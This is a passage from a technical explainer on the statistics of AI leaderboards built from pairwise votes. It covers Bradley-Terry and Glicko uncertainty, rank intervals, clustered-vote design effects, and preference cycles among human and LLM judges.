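For 100 votes between equally strong items, the standard error is 0.2 in log-odds, or 35 Elo points. Halving it takes 400 votes. Lopsided matches are less informative. If one item wins 90% of the time, the standard error from 100 votes is 58 points, and at 99% it is 175. So a strong new model's wins over weak ones give only a rough estimate of its rating. In November 2026, the top two models on Arena were seven points apart. A lead that small would equal 1.96 standard errors, the usual threshold for 95% confidence, only after about 9,500 direct comparisons.

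### Paths between items

Many pairs of items on a large leaderboard are rarely compared, so most evidence about their difference comes indirectly, through comparisons with other items. In *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs*, Han, Luo and Xu (2026) analyse a set of comparisons as an electrical circuit. Each comparison is a wire whose conductance is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability that one item beats the other, so comparisons between evenly matched items have the highest conductance. The effective resistance between two items is the resistance of the single wire that could replace the whole circuit between them. Under suitable conditions and with enough data, it equals the variance of the estimated difference, which is the standard error squared.

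The usual rules for circuits then apply. Suppose A, B and C are equally strong, with 100 votes between A and B, 100 between B and C, and none between A and C. Each link has a resistance of 0.04. The two links are in series, so their resistances add to 0.08, and the standard error of the rating difference between A and C is 49 Elo points. Another 100 votes directly between A and C would reduce it to 28 points, compared with 35 from those direct votes alone. If only ten votes link one generation of models to the next, the standard error of the difference between a model in one and a model in the other is at least 110 points, however many votes there are within each generation.

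Han and colleagues prove a bound on the errors of all pairs at once. Up to a constant, it is

√(R × ln n) + (ln n)² / λ

where R is the pair's effective resistance in the unweighted version of the circuit, n is the number of items, and λ is the spectral gap, which is small when a few cuts would nearly split the graph. Earlier proofs often required items to have similar numbers of comparisons. The new one allows very uneven schedules, which suits Arena, where vote counts differ greatly between models. In a random design, it is enough that every pair's chance of meeting is well above (ln n)²/n, or about 9% for 427 items, ignoring constants.

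Ordinary confidence intervals also assume that errors follow a normal curve. Han and colleagues prove that they do only for pairs whose first term is clearly larger than the second, and they cite earlier experiments on severely unbalanced graphs in which errors did not follow one. An interval for two models that have each been compared many times could therefore be less reliable than it looks if other parts of the leaderboard are weakly connected.

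### Error bars on single scores

Leaderboards usually print an error bar beside each score, but the size of the bar depends partly on where the analyst chooses to put the scale's zero. If an analyst fixes one model's score at zero, that model has no error bar, and every other bar measures uncertainty about the distance from it. *Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons in General Graphs and Graphs with Locality* (2023) recommends measuring errors for pairs of items instead.

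In an example with four models of about equal strength, 10,000 votes compare A with B, another 10,000 compare C with D, and only 100 votes, between A and C, connect the two pairs. If the scores sum to zero, A and B each have a 95% interval of about ±34 Elo points, because those 100 votes give only a rough estimate of how the pairs compare. That uncertainty shifts A's and B's scores together, so the interval for the difference between them is only ±7. If A leads B by 15 points, there is strong evidence that A is better, even though their error bars mostly overlap.

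If the 95% intervals of a single pair chosen in advance don't overlap, the difference is significant at the 5% level, because the standard error of a difference is never larger than the sum of the two separate standard errors. If the intervals do overlap, the difference may or may not be significant.

### How Glicko updates a rating

Elo's formula changes the rating of a player with five games as much as that of a player with five thousand, if both have the same K. Glicko, which Glickman devised in the mid-1990s, also tracks each player's rating deviation (RD), which expresses the uncertainty about the rating as a standard deviation. A player rated 1,500 with an RD of 50 has a 95% chance, under the model, of a true strength between 1,402 and 1,598. Newcomers usually start at 1,500 with an RD of 350. This starting point is a normal prior with a standard deviation of 2.0 in log-odds, which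 is slightly weaker than adding one invented win and one invented loss to the player's record.

Glickman's *GLICKO-BOOST*, which describes a later extension, also restates the original equations. The system processes all games from a rating period, such as a month, together. It first computes a discount for each opponent's uncertainty:

g = 1 / √(1 + 3q² × RD(opponent)² / π²), with q = ln(10)/400 = 0.00576

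The expected result is Elo's, except that the discount shrinks the rating gap:

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−g × (r − r(opponent)) / 400))

The games supply information, which adds to what the old rating already contained:

1/d² = q² × sum of g² × E × (1 − E)

1/(new RD)² = 1/RD² + 1/d²

Finally, the rating moves by the discounted surprises, where S is the actual result:

new r = r + q × (new RD)² × sum of g × (S − E)

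*Glicko Rating System* (Needham, 2013) uses code to work through Glickman's example, in which a player rated 1,500 with a rating deviation (RD) of 200 wins one game and loses two.

| Opponent's rating | Opponent's RD | Result | g | E | g × (S − E) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,400 | 30 | Win | 0.995 | 0.639 | +0.359 |
| 1,550 | 100 | Loss | 0.953 | 0.432 | −0.412 |
| 1,700 | 300 | Loss | 0.724 | 0.303 | −0.219 |

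The surprises sum to −0.272, and d is about 232. The new RD is 151.4, so the multiplier q × (new RD)² is 132. The rating therefore falls by 36 points, to 1,464.

That multiplier works like Elo's K, but it adjusts automatically to the player's RD. For one game against an equal opponent with a precisely known rating, it is 350 for a newcomer and 14 for a player with an RD of 50. A win therefore raises the newcomer's rating by 175 points and the other player's by 7.

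The third opponent in the table shows how an uncertain rating counts for less. A win would have added 0.76 to the sum of surprises if the 1,700 rating had been exact, but only 0.50 with an RD of 300. Ratings Central's *Examples of Point Changes* explains that an opponent rated 1500±200 might really be 1700 or only 1300, and that a win over a 1300 player should earn fewer points. The ICCF (2025), the federation for correspondence chess, uses an extension of Glicko for the same reason.

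Between periods, the uncertainty grows again:

RD at the next period = √(RD² + c²), up to a maximum of 350

A federation chooses c by judging how quickly old results become outdated. If it takes 100 idle periods for an RD to rise from 50 back to 350, c is 34.6, and ten idle periods raise an RD from 50 to 120.

Glicko saves a lot of storage by keeping one RD per player, but it discards the correlations between players' errors. To predict a game, Glickman combines the two players' deviations as √(RD(A)² + RD(B)²), which treats their errors as independent. With the four models above, this would put the standard error of the difference between A and B at about 25 points instead of 3.5.

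### Volatility and cautious scores

A constant c assumes that everyone's skill drifts at the same rate. In *The Glicko-2 System for Rating Players in Head-to-Head Competition*, Glickman (2000) replaces c with a third number for each player, volatility, to account for sudden surges in skill. Volatility typically starts at 0.06 in log-odds, or about 10 Elo points per period. A run of results that contradicts the rating raises the volatility, which widens the RD and lets the rating move further. Once the results become consistent, the rating settles again.

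Glicko-boost uses a simpler rule, which enlarges a player's RD and rates the games again if the player's results beat expectations by more than 1.96 standard deviations. In Glickman's illustration, one player's RD goes from 120 to 153. Reacting only to unexpectedly good results makes sense for improving juniors, but the rule would miss a hosted AI model that had become worse.

Microsoft's TrueSkill, which Xbox Live has used since 2005, also stores a mean and a standard deviation for each player. It builds on the Thurstone model and handles teams. Its leaderboards show a cautious score, the mean minus three standard deviations. Under the model, a player's true skill has about a 99.9% chance of exceeding this score. A newcomer with the default mean of 25 and standard deviation of 8.33 therefore appears at zero.

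A cautious score, set three standard deviations below the estimate, would stop a model from topping a leaderboard after a lucky first day. But suppose an established model has a score of 1,500 with a standard deviation of 3, and a newcomer has 1,515 with a standard deviation of 10. The established model has the higher cautious score, 1,491 against 1,485, although the newcomer has about a 93% chance of being better if the errors are independent. Cautious scores also rise as votes accumulate, even if the estimate of quality doesn't change. They seem reasonable for awarding first place but less so for choosing which model to use.

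### Which parts suit AI models

For a fixed checkpoint (one saved set of a network's parameters), c should be zero because the checkpoint's skill does not change. Glicko is then roughly a game-by-game approximation to a Bradley–Terry fit with a normal prior. Since a computer can refit the whole leaderboard, there is little reason to use the approximation unless scores must change after every vote.

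A company can, however, change a hosted model's instructions, filters or parameters without changing its name. Volatility could in principle reveal the change, but only with plenty of data. Even with 2,300 votes before the change and 2,300 after, all against equally strong opponents with well-measured ratings, a true drop of 20 Elo points would be statistically significant only about half the time.

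Voters and prompts change too. If more users start asking for code, the ratings of models that are good at code will rise together and others will fall. Glicko's drift term fits this poorly because it assumes each player changes independently. Fitting recent votes separately seems a better check, although it widens the intervals.

### Rating inflation and old scores

Chess ratings have a related problem because nothing in the update formula keeps their median fixed. Elo originally aimed for a median of 1,500 among US Chess Federation members, according to a page from the University at Buffalo. When two players have the same K, the winner gains as many points as the loser loses. If a newcomer enters at 1,500, falls to 1,200 and quits, other players keep the 300 points, which inflates their ratings. A junior who enters at 1,000 and improves to 1,800 takes 800 points from opponents and deflates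 theirs.

Scrabble has had trouble with rating deflation. A report on ratings by WESPA (2024), an international Scrabble association, describes established players unfairly losing points to fast-improving opponents whose ratings lagged behind their skill. One contributor dated the problem to 2006. An earlier remedy had given extra points to badly underrated players and compensated their opponents.

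In 1972 Bobby Fischer was the only chess player rated above 2,700. In recent years there have been dozens. Better training may explain part of the increase, and rating inflation another part. Game results cannot show how much each contributed, because today's masters cannot play Fischer as he was in 1972.

This transfer of points does not occur in a Bradley–Terry refit, because newcomers bring no starting rating into the pool. But the zero of its scale can still move. *Arena-Rank*, LMArena's announcement of its open-source ranking software, fits a public set of about 140,000 votes and gives the leader, Gemini 2.5 Pro, a rating of 1,124. The leader of Arena's full table in November 2026 had a rating of 1,527. The two fits have different zeros, so the 403-point gap does not measure progress.

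AI developers can enter an old checkpoint in new comparisons, an option that chess lacks. If a leaderboard keeps pairing a few old models with new ones, it can put both generations on one scale under current voters and prompts. Test designers do much the same when they repeat some questions in successive versions of an exam. Once a company withdraws an old model, only old votes are available for comparing it with other models.

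### Arena's intervals and rank spread

Arena first computed its intervals with the bootstrap, which repeatedly draws a new set of votes at random from the real ones, allowing repeats, and refits all the scores. The middle 95% of a model's refitted scores form its interval. LMArena later switched to a closed-form calculation, which gets the variances from a formula without refitting. Together with other improvements, this made the software over 30 times faster. In the 140,000-vote example, Gemini 2.5 Pro has a variance of 10.85, so its interval extends 1.96 × √10.85, or about 6.5 points, on either side of its score. An earlier preview version of the same model has a variance of 65.67, which gives an interval of ±15.9 points.

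Arena also publishes a rank spread, the best and worst ranks that the intervals allow. A model's best rank is one plus the number of models whose intervals lie entirely above its own. Its worst rank is one plus the number of other models whose upper limits exceed its lower limit.

| Model | Score | 95% interval | Rank spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,500 | 1,494–1,506 | 1–2 |
| B | 1,490 | 1,482–1,498 | 1–3 |
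| C | 1,480 | 1,475–1,485 | 2–3 |
| D | 1,470 | 1,466–1,474 | 4–4 |

Arena calls two models tied if their rank spreads overlap. By that rule A and C are tied, because both could be second, even though their score intervals do not overlap. A comparison of two particular models should use the interval for the difference between their scores.

The rank spread has no stated probability of containing the true rank. Requiring whole intervals to separate is strict, because two equal models with independent errors of the same size would separate by chance only about 0.6% of the time. But the risk grows in a crowded part of the table, where a model with twenty equals could have as high as an 11% chance of at least one false separation. On a board with 427 models, about 21 of the 95% score intervals would be expected to miss the true score even if every assumption holds.

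### Ranks with a stated coverage

In *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards*, Neuhof and Benjamini (2026) start from tests of differences between models instead. For each model, they test whether each of the others is better or worse. They make the tests stricter because they run many of them, then count the significant results. If three models are significantly better, the best possible rank is fourth. The resulting interval has at least a 95% probability of containing a given model's true rank, provided the tests are valid.

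They applied this to 45 models in Arena's 140,000-vote dataset. Compared with Arena's rank spreads, 23 intervals were identical, 21 were wider and one was narrower. OpenAI's o3, in second place, had a range of 2–7 under both methods. The range for a model in 24th place widened from 19–29 to 17–29. Arena's simple rule therefore works reasonably well on this dataset, although it has no guarantee.

In Neuhof and Benjamini's simulations with some models exactly tied, intervals from bootstrapping the ranks directly covered the true ranks about 66% of the time, compared with 98% for the test-based intervals. This was a demanding standard, because an interval had to include every position that the tied models could occupy. The failure is still relevant because near-ties are common on real leaderboards.

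If the result for each model has a 95% chance of being right, the chance that the whole table is right can be lower. Someone who reads the whole ranking, or picks out its most striking entry, needs a joint guarantee, which covers all the models at once. *csranks* (2024), an R package, offers both kinds of guarantee, as well as a set of candidates for the top few places. The simplest joint method divides the permitted 5% error among all pairs of models. With 427 models, each difference must then exceed about 5.0 standard errors, instead of 1.96, to count as statistically significant. Methods that use the correlations between differences can lower this threshold.

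*Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification* (Avelar Menendez, Liu and Dai, 2026) extends this approach to rankings that change with the prompt. Each model's score is a base value plus an adjustment for features of the prompt, such as its length or whether it involves code. For a chosen type of prompt, the method simulates the largest standardized error among all the score differences of interest and makes every interval wide enough to cover that error 95% of the time. The order of two models counts as resolved only if the interval for the difference between their scores excludes zero. Using only the differences that involve one model gives an interval for that model's rank, and using all pairs gives rank intervals that hold jointly for all models.

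They tested ten models on the 140,000-vote dataset, with ten prompt categories. Most intervals were wide. For prompts tagged only as technical accuracy, Grok-4 ranked sixth with an interval of 1–10, so the data didn't constrain its rank at all. For prompts tagged only as specificity, it ranked first with an interval of 1–1. Each of the 100 intervals in the published tables has its own 95% guarantee, so about five could miss the true rank, and the most striking one deserves some suspicion. Real prompts often have several tags, and the estimate for a single tag assumes that the tags' effects are additive.

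### Votes that share a user or a prompt

Avelar Menendez and colleagues split multi-turn conversations into separate comparisons and treat the comparisons as independent. A bootstrap that resamples individual votes also assumes independence. But someone who likes long answers will probably like them again in the next vote, so ten votes from one person carry less information than ten votes from different people.

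Survey statisticians summarize the loss as a design effect, the factor by which clustering multiplies the variance:

design effect = 1 + (mean cluster size − 1) × ICC

The intraclass correlation (ICC) measures how similar results within a cluster are. With 20 votes per user and an ICC of 0.1, the design effect is 2.9. Arena's 9.2 million votes would then carry about as much information as 3.2 million independent votes, and its intervals should be 1.7 times as wide.

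These numbers are only illustrative. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading*, a 2026 analysis of Arena votes, notes that the data do not identify voters, so outsiders cannot calculate the ICC. The correction for a particular pair of models may be smaller, because random pairing rarely shows a user the same two models twice. Uneven participation makes the correction larger. If 990 people vote once and ten people vote 1,000 times, the mean is 11 votes per person, but the average vote comes from someone who cast 910. With an ICC of 0.1, the design effect is 2 if calculated from the mean of 11, and 92 if calculated from 910, which is the appropriate figure here. A site that can identify its users can avoid the formula by bootstrapping over users, keeping all of each user's votes together, instead of over single votes.

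The same applies to shared prompts. An LLM judge that compares every pair of 20 models on 500 prompts produces 95,000 comparisons, but these contain only 500 independent samples of what people might ask. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) applies the design effect to MMLU-Pro, a benchmark with 12,032 questions in 14 subjects. At about 859 questions per subject, even an ICC of 0.01 gives a design effect of 9.6. The correction changed the verdict mainly for three pairs of neighbouring models in the top ten. The correction is appropriate if the 14 subjects represent a wider range, but not if they are the only subjects of interest.

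### Errors that more votes do not remove

All these intervals describe chance error around the value that the votes and the formula converge to. Suppose two models are equally good, but one writes longer answers and wins 52% of votes for that reason alone. Its lead converges to 14 Elo points, and with 10,000 votes the 95% interval is about ±7, so it excludes the correct answer of zero. Intervals can also shrink around a biased answer when judges differ. They also don't account for a company testing several private variants and publishing only the best.

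The Bradley–Terry model can also be wrong. If preferences contain cycles, no set of scores can reproduce them, and the interval only describes uncertainty in the best-fitting scores. Fang and colleagues point out that the usual theory also assumes that the choice of pairs does not depend on the items' strengths. These intervals also leave out the uncertainty within reward models.

Even if voters are honest and the statistical model is correct, the votes may not represent the users or tasks of interest. If programmers cast most of the votes, an AI model's score may be a poor guide to how well it suits lawyers, even when its interval is narrow. Neuhof and Benjamini address part of this problem with prediction intervals for a model's rank on a new task. They compute the model's rank interval on each known task, then take a range that covers most of those intervals. The coverage guarantee holds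 only if the new task comes from the same population as the known ones, and they set it at just 45% in their benchmark examples. Many models still had wide ranges, and more data per task would not necessarily narrow them, because a model can rank near the top in one subject and in the middle in another.

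## Cycles: what one score cannot represent, and how often cycles occur

If people tend to prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of Bradley–Terry scores can reproduce their preferences. The software still returns three scores, with no warning that they describe every pair wrongly.

### Strong stochastic transitivity

The condition that keeps the Bradley–Terry and Thurstone models from fitting a rock-paper-scissors pattern is called strong stochastic transitivity. With P(A,B) for the probability that A beats B, it is that

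if P(A,B) ≥ ½ and P(B,C) ≥ ½, then P(A,C) ≥ the larger of P(A,B) and P(B,C)

Every model built on score differences implies strong stochastic transitivity. In such a model, P(A,B) = F(s(A) − s(B)), where F is an increasing function and F(0) = ½. If A has at least an even chance against B, and B against C, then s(A) − s(B) and s(B) − s(C) are both at least zero. Their sum, s(A) − s(C), is therefore at least as large as either difference, and because F is increasing, P(A,C) is at least as large as both P(A,B) and P(B,C). This holds for any such F, so the model still can't represent cycles if the Bradley–Terry curve is replaced with Thurstone's or any other.

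Weak stochastic transitivity only requires P(A,C) to be at least ½. A cycle violates even this condition, but a one-score model can also fail to fit data that contain no cycle. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, each 75% of the time. Strong transitivity holds, but no scores fit, because the gap between A and C would have to be twice the gap between A and B and still give the same probability. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) uses the term linear stochastic transitivity for the stricter condition that suitable scores and a suitable F exist.

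### A cycle under even and uneven schedules

Suppose A beats B 70% of the time, B beats C 70% of the time, and C beats A 70% of the time. If each pair meets 100 times, every item wins 100 of its 200 matches. The model fits best when each item's expected wins equal its actual wins, which happens here when all three scores are equal. It therefore predicts 50% for every match, which is off by 20 percentage points for each pair, and more matches don't reduce the error.

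Now suppose C and A meet only ten times, and C wins seven. The best fit puts A ahead of B by some amount d, and B ahead of C by the same amount. A has won 73 matches, so

100 × σ(d) + 10 × σ(2d) = 73

The solution is d = 0.63, or 109 Elo points. The model ranks A first and C last, and gives A a 78% chance of beating C, although the true chance is 30%. The order becomes B, C, A if A and B are the pair that rarely meets, and C, A, B if B and C are. The schedule alone determines which of the three finishes first.

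Arena gives extra weight to rarely drawn pairs, which would make the three scores equal again. This would remove the false ranking, but the 50% predictions would still be wrong.

### Where apparent cycles come from

Many cycles in real records arise by chance. If three items are equally good and a judge compares each pair once, two of the eight equally likely sets of results are cycles, a rate of 25%. Cycles are still common when one item is clearly better. With true win rates of 75%, 75% and 90%, which fit the Bradley–Terry model exactly, 11% of such triples form a cycle.

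Under the Bradley–Terry model, a chance cycle is equally likely to run in either direction. The probability that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A is the product of the three strengths divided by the product of the three pairwise sums, and reversing all three results gives the same expression. A real cycle is more likely to run in one direction, with probabilities of 34% one way and 3% the other in the 70% example, so repeating the same three comparisons a few times would usually distinguish it from luck.

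A single judge can also produce real cycles by applying different standards to different pairs. For example, a judge might pick the more accurate answer when accuracy differs by at least ten points, and the shorter one otherwise. Suppose answer A scores 90 for accuracy and has 300 words, B scores 84 and has 200, and C scores 78 and has 100. The judge prefers B to A and C to B for brevity, but A to C for accuracy. Amos Tversky reported intransitive choices by people in 1969, and *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity* (Toyoda, 2026) cites later studies of such choices in honey bees and gray jays.

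Pooling judges' preferences can create a cycle even when every judge is consistent. Suppose a third of judges rank three answers A, B, C, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B. Two-thirds of judges then prefer A to B, two-thirds B to C, and two-thirds C to A. This is called the Condorcet paradox, after the mathematician who described it in 1785.

If each voter is equally likely to rank three answers in any order, the majority preferences form a cycle 5.6% of the time with three voters and 8.8% of the time with a very large electorate. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves, by dividing the answers into separate groups of three, that a cycle becomes more likely as answers are added. With 30 answers and a large electorate, that argument gives a probability of at least 60%. The real probability should be lower, because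 real voters agree far more than random rankings would. Nearly everyone ranks a useless answer last, for example.

Majority cycles can also appear in benchmark results when each measure's ranking of the models is treated as a vote. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) searched published results on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark, for sets of three models and three measures that formed a cycle, and found at least one in 51 of 57 subjects. The measures included running time and output length as well as correctness. A single cycle was enough to count a subject, so the result shows how easily measures conflict but not what share of the combinations form cycles.

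The remedy for a cycle depends on which of these sources produced it. More votes will remove chance cycles, and a more careful judge may remove those caused by inconsistent standards, but neither helps with cycles caused by pooling. For those, the natural step is to fit separate scores for groups of users who want different things. Arena's public data make it hard to tell whether individual voters are inconsistent or different voters disagree, because a prompt almost never recurs across different pairs of models.

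### Counting circular triads

In 1940 Maurice Kendall and Bernard Babington Smith published a way to check whether a judge is doing better than guessing. The judge compares every pair of n items once, and the analyst counts circular triads, the sets of three items that form a cycle. There is no need to inspect each triple. In a triple without a cycle, exactly one item beats the other two, so an item with w wins accounts for w(w − 1)/2 such triples. Subtracting these from the total gives

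circular triads = n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 − sum of w(w − 1)/2

*Can LLMs Rank?* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2026) also gives the largest possible number of circular triples, which is n(n² − 1)/24 when n is odd and n(n² − 4)/24 when it is even. The coefficient of consistency is one minus the ratio of the actual number to this maximum. If five items have 4, 2, 2, 1 and 1 wins, two of the ten triples are circular, the maximum is five, and the coefficient is 0.6.

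A judge who flips a coin for each comparison makes a quarter of all triads circular on average. With eight items that is 14 out of 56, with a standard deviation of 3.2, so a judge with only five circular triads is very unlikely to be guessing. Passing this test only rules out pure guesswork, because a judge who always picks the longer answer also gets a perfect consistency coefficient, whatever the answers contain.

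The test also can't establish that preferences are transitive, because it may find no cycles simply for lack of data. Toyoda instead takes a violation of weak transitivity as the null hypothesis and tests whether the data reject it. If A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, each in 60% of votes, rejecting a violation at the 5% level takes about 105 votes per pair. With 51% majorities, it takes about 10,600. Toyoda's test assumes that every pair has the same number of votes, which is rarely true of leaderboards.

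In *Hypothesis Testing for Generalized Thurstone Models*, Makur and Singh (2025) test more broadly whether any set of scores fits the data for a chosen curve F. They measure misfit as the distance between the true win probabilities and the closest probabilities that scores could produce. With n models and k votes per pair, the smallest misfit that a test can reliably detect shrinks in proportion to 1/√(nk). Quadrupling the number of models therefore halves the smallest detectable misfit if the number of votes per pair stays the same.

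### Splitting results into a ranking and a cyclic part

HodgeRank, which Xiaoye Jiang and colleagues published in 2011, measures how much of a record a ranking can explain. Applied to log-odds, it uses least squares to find the scores whose differences best fit the observed values. Those differences form the ranking part, and the rest is cyclic.

Suppose A beats B 80% of the time, B beats C 70% of the time, and A beats C 60% of the time. The log-odds are 1.39, 0.85 and 0.41. Adding them around the loop from A to B to C and back to A gives 1.39 + 0.85 − 0.41 = 1.83. If the log-odds were differences between scores, this sum would be zero. If the three pairs have equal weight, HodgeRank assigns a third of the sum, 0.61, to each pair as the cyclic part.

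| Pair | Observed log-odds | Ranking part | Cyclic part | Win rate from ranking part alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 1.39 | 0.78 | +0.61 | 69% |
| B over C | 0.85 | 0.24 | +0.61 | 56% |
| A over C | 0.41 | 1.01 | −0.61 | 73% |

This example has no majority cycle, so a count of circular triads would be zero, yet 40% of the sum of squared log-odds is cyclic. In the 70% cycle, the ranking part is zero, so the whole sum is cyclic.

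Some inconsistencies appear only in longer loops. If four models are compared in a ring, with no votes across the diagonals, there are no triangles to check, but the log-odds around the ring may still not sum to zero. Pokharel and colleagues say that HodgeRank separates inconsistencies in these longer loops from those in triangles.

Chance also contributes to the cyclic part, so estimates of it need error bars. With 100 votes per pair, the loop sum of 1.83 in the table above has a standard error of 0.39, so chance is an unlikely explanation if the triple was chosen in advance. But the leaderboard with 427 models has nearly 13 million triples, and the largest loop sums would look like real cycles even if the Bradley–Terry model were exactly true.

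### Scores with more than one dimension

To predict a cycle, a model needs a term that depends on the match-up. The simplest version gives each item two extra numbers, u and v:

log-odds that A beats B = s(A) − s(B) + u(A)v(B) − u(B)v(A)

Swapping A and B reverses the sign of the whole right-hand side, as it should. Chen and Joachims proposed a form of this for games in 2016, called the blade-chest model, where u represents a player's weapon and v represents the spot an opponent can hit. Multidimensional Elo adds the same kind of term to an Elo rating.

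To represent the 70% cycle this way, we can give the three items equal scores and space them evenly around a circle of radius 1, with u and v as coordinates. The extra term is then 0.87 for each item against the next one round the circle, which gives a win rate of 70%.

General preference models extend this to texts. A network turns each answer into a list of numbers instead of a single reward, and a fixed formula combines two lists into the probability that one answer is preferred to the other. Like an ordinary reward model, the network can handle answers that nobody has compared, and it processes each answer only once, rather than once per comparison.

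Representing cycles this way takes more data. Adding one pair of numbers triples the number of values per item, and with enough pairs the model can reproduce any table of win rates, including results that are due to chance. An item's score can draw on evidence from all its opponents, but a match-up term depends on results between particular kinds of opponents, which may be scarce. The result is also harder to use. A buyer can use a single score to see which model comes first, and a training algorithm can maximize it, but a position on a circle can't be used for either purpose.

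### Voting rules and equilibria

One can also choose a winner directly from the pairwise results. The Borda count ranks items by their average win rate. Copeland's rule counts how many opponents each item beats by a majority. An item that beats every other item by a majority is a Condorcet winner, and many voting rules choose it when one exists. Fang and colleagues note that counting rules like Borda are fast and robust but ignore indirect evidence from shared opponents.

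Nash learning from human feedback, which Rémi Munos and colleagues proposed in 2023, treats choosing an answer as a game between two players. Each player picks an answer, and their payoff is the probability that a judge prefers it to the other player's. At a Nash equilibrium, neither player can gain by changing strategy, so each uses a mix of answers that no rival beats more than half the time. If there is a Condorcet winner, both players always pick it. In the 70% cycle, they pick each answer a third of the time.

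The rules can disagree when a cycle is lopsided, for example when A beats B 90% of the time, B beats C 60% of the time, and C beats A 60% of the time.

| Item | Average win rate | Opponents beaten by a majority | Share at equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 65% | 1 | 1/6 |
| B | 35% | 1 | 1/6 |
| C | 50% | 1 | 2/3 |

Borda ranks A first because A wins most often, and so does Bradley–Terry if every pair is compared equally often. Copeland's rule produces a three-way tie. The equilibrium mixture puts the most weight on C, because C loses only to B, and a rival would rarely play B when A beats it so heavily. A is the better choice against a random opponent, while the equilibrium mixture is safer against an opponent who picks the best reply.

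Nash learning replaces the reward model with a preference model that compares two answers. It then trains the language model against versions of itself, with the usual penalty for moving away from the reference model. Mixing works better for a chatbot, which can give different answers on different occasions, than for a leaderboard, whose readers want to know which model to use.

### Cycles in sport and in human votes

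A raw count of cycles in sport mostly measures luck. In the 2025 baseball season, the best team's maximum-likelihood score was 1.37 log-odds above the worst team's. If those scores were exactly right and each pair in a group of three teams played once, the chance of a cycle would be between 16% and 25%, depending on the teams. A cycle rate of 20% would therefore not be evidence against giving each team a single score.

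Stronger evidence comes from games in which players choose among competing strategies. Toyoda cites three studies that report intransitive patterns in e-sports. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) describes research on a range of games, which found that cycles are most common among strategies of middling strength and rarer among the strongest and weakest.

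Human votes on AI outputs show a similar pattern. *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (2026) examines seven tables of win rates, covering text, images, video, vision and search. Strong transitivity fails in all seven and weak transitivity in four, but every table has a Condorcet winner.

The violations are weaker evidence against transitivity than they seem. In one table of eight image generators, model B beats D with 52%, D beats C with 52%, and C beats B with 51%. A 51% majority, like a seven-point lead on Arena, takes thousands of votes to confirm, and the analysis doesn't test whether chance could explain the cycles. The table's 56 triples contain at most one other cycle, depending on how the percentages were rounded. Four models in the middle of the table are nearly equal, and four equally good models would produce one cycle on average by chance. Chance can just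 as easily produce violations of strong transitivity, because when two models are nearly equal, small errors determine which does better against a third.

Some win rates in the Chatbot Arena table may also be based on very few votes, because the selection rule required only one comparison per pair of models.

*Ranking Unraveled* (2024) looked at every chain in Arena's votes in which one model beat a second by a majority and the second beat a third, and checked whether the final ranking kept all three in that order. Bradley–Terry kept 77% of the chains and Elo 68%. The 23% that Bradley–Terry didn't keep aren't all cycles, since a ranking can also go against a narrow majority that conflicts with stronger evidence from other opponents.

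### Cycles in the choices of LLM judges

LLM judges are easier to study because a researcher can ask one judge about every pair. Xu and colleagues used instructions from AlpacaEval, a benchmark of open-ended requests, and compared the answers of three models at a time. Two judges each saw every pair twice in each order, and the researchers averaged the results. Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, had four judges compare eight summaries of each of 30 documents, asking about each pair three times. Denney and DiGiuseppe (2026), in *JEV versus LLMs*, tested JEV, a commercial model released in September 2026 that returns probabilities for a fixed set of answers instead of text.

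| Judge | Cyclic triples | Source |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 21–23% | Xu and colleagues |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 4–8% | Xu and colleagues |
| Mistral-Small-3.1 | 4.1% | Gupta and Kumar (coherence) |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 2.2% | Gupta and Kumar (coherence) |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1.4% | Gupta and Kumar (coherence) |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.8% | Gupta and Kumar (coherence) |
| JEV | 0.8% | Denney and DiGiuseppe |
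| Coin flips | 25% | |

The rates come from different tasks, so we can't use them to rank the judges. GPT-3.5-Turbo was close to guessing, and the order of the two answers affected its choices on more than 96% of instructions. GPT-4-Turbo produced the most cycles when the three models it was comparing were about equally good, as expected if many cycles come from near-ties. It still produced some cycles on instructions where swapping the order changed none of its choices, so position bias can't be the only cause. Asking the judge to reason step by step reduced position bias but increased the number of cycles.

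Averaging removed most cycles. When Xu and colleagues averaged GPT-4-Turbo's preferences over all instructions, they found no cycles among 20 models (1,140 triples). The averages still departed from a single score in smaller ways. GPT-4-Turbo's own answers tied with GPT-4o's, and GPT-4o beat Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time, so a single score predicts that GPT-4-Turbo would also beat Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time. It actually did so 72% of the time.

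Gupta and Kumar stress that low averages hide bad cases. Between 33% and 67% of documents had at least one cycle, depending on the judge and the quality being judged, and in the worst case 17 of a document's 56 triples were cyclic. The share of documents is high partly because one cyclic triple among the 56 is enough to count a document. Gupta and Kumar also tried to repair the rankings by reversing the fewest comparisons needed to remove every cycle. Compared with a simple win rate, this brought one judge's ranking of the eight systems closer to the human ranking, moved another's further away and left two unchanged. Each change was a single pair of systems trading places.

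Ties can inflate the reported rate of cycles. Wang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *TrustJudge*, found inconsistencies in 15.2% of cases with Llama-3.1-70B as the judge. However, they examined sets of four or five answers and also counted contradictions involving ties, such as A tying with B, B tying with C, and A beating C. These made up most of the inconsistencies. The rate fell to 4.4% when they added up the judge's probabilities from both orders of the answers, instead of declaring a tie whenever the judge's two verdicts differed.

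Pokharel and colleagues make a stronger claim against the Bradley–Terry model. They asked three small language models to decide which of two people should get housing or emergency care first. Under the Bradley–Terry model, if scores are equally spaced, the share of cyclic triples falls towards zero as items are added, because most triples then contain items with very different scores. In their data, the share stayed flat as the number of people grew. However, they varied that number by drawing random subsets of one fixed group. A random triple from a random subset is also a random triple from the whole group, so the expected share would stay flat for any judge, including one that follows the Bradley–Terry model exactly.

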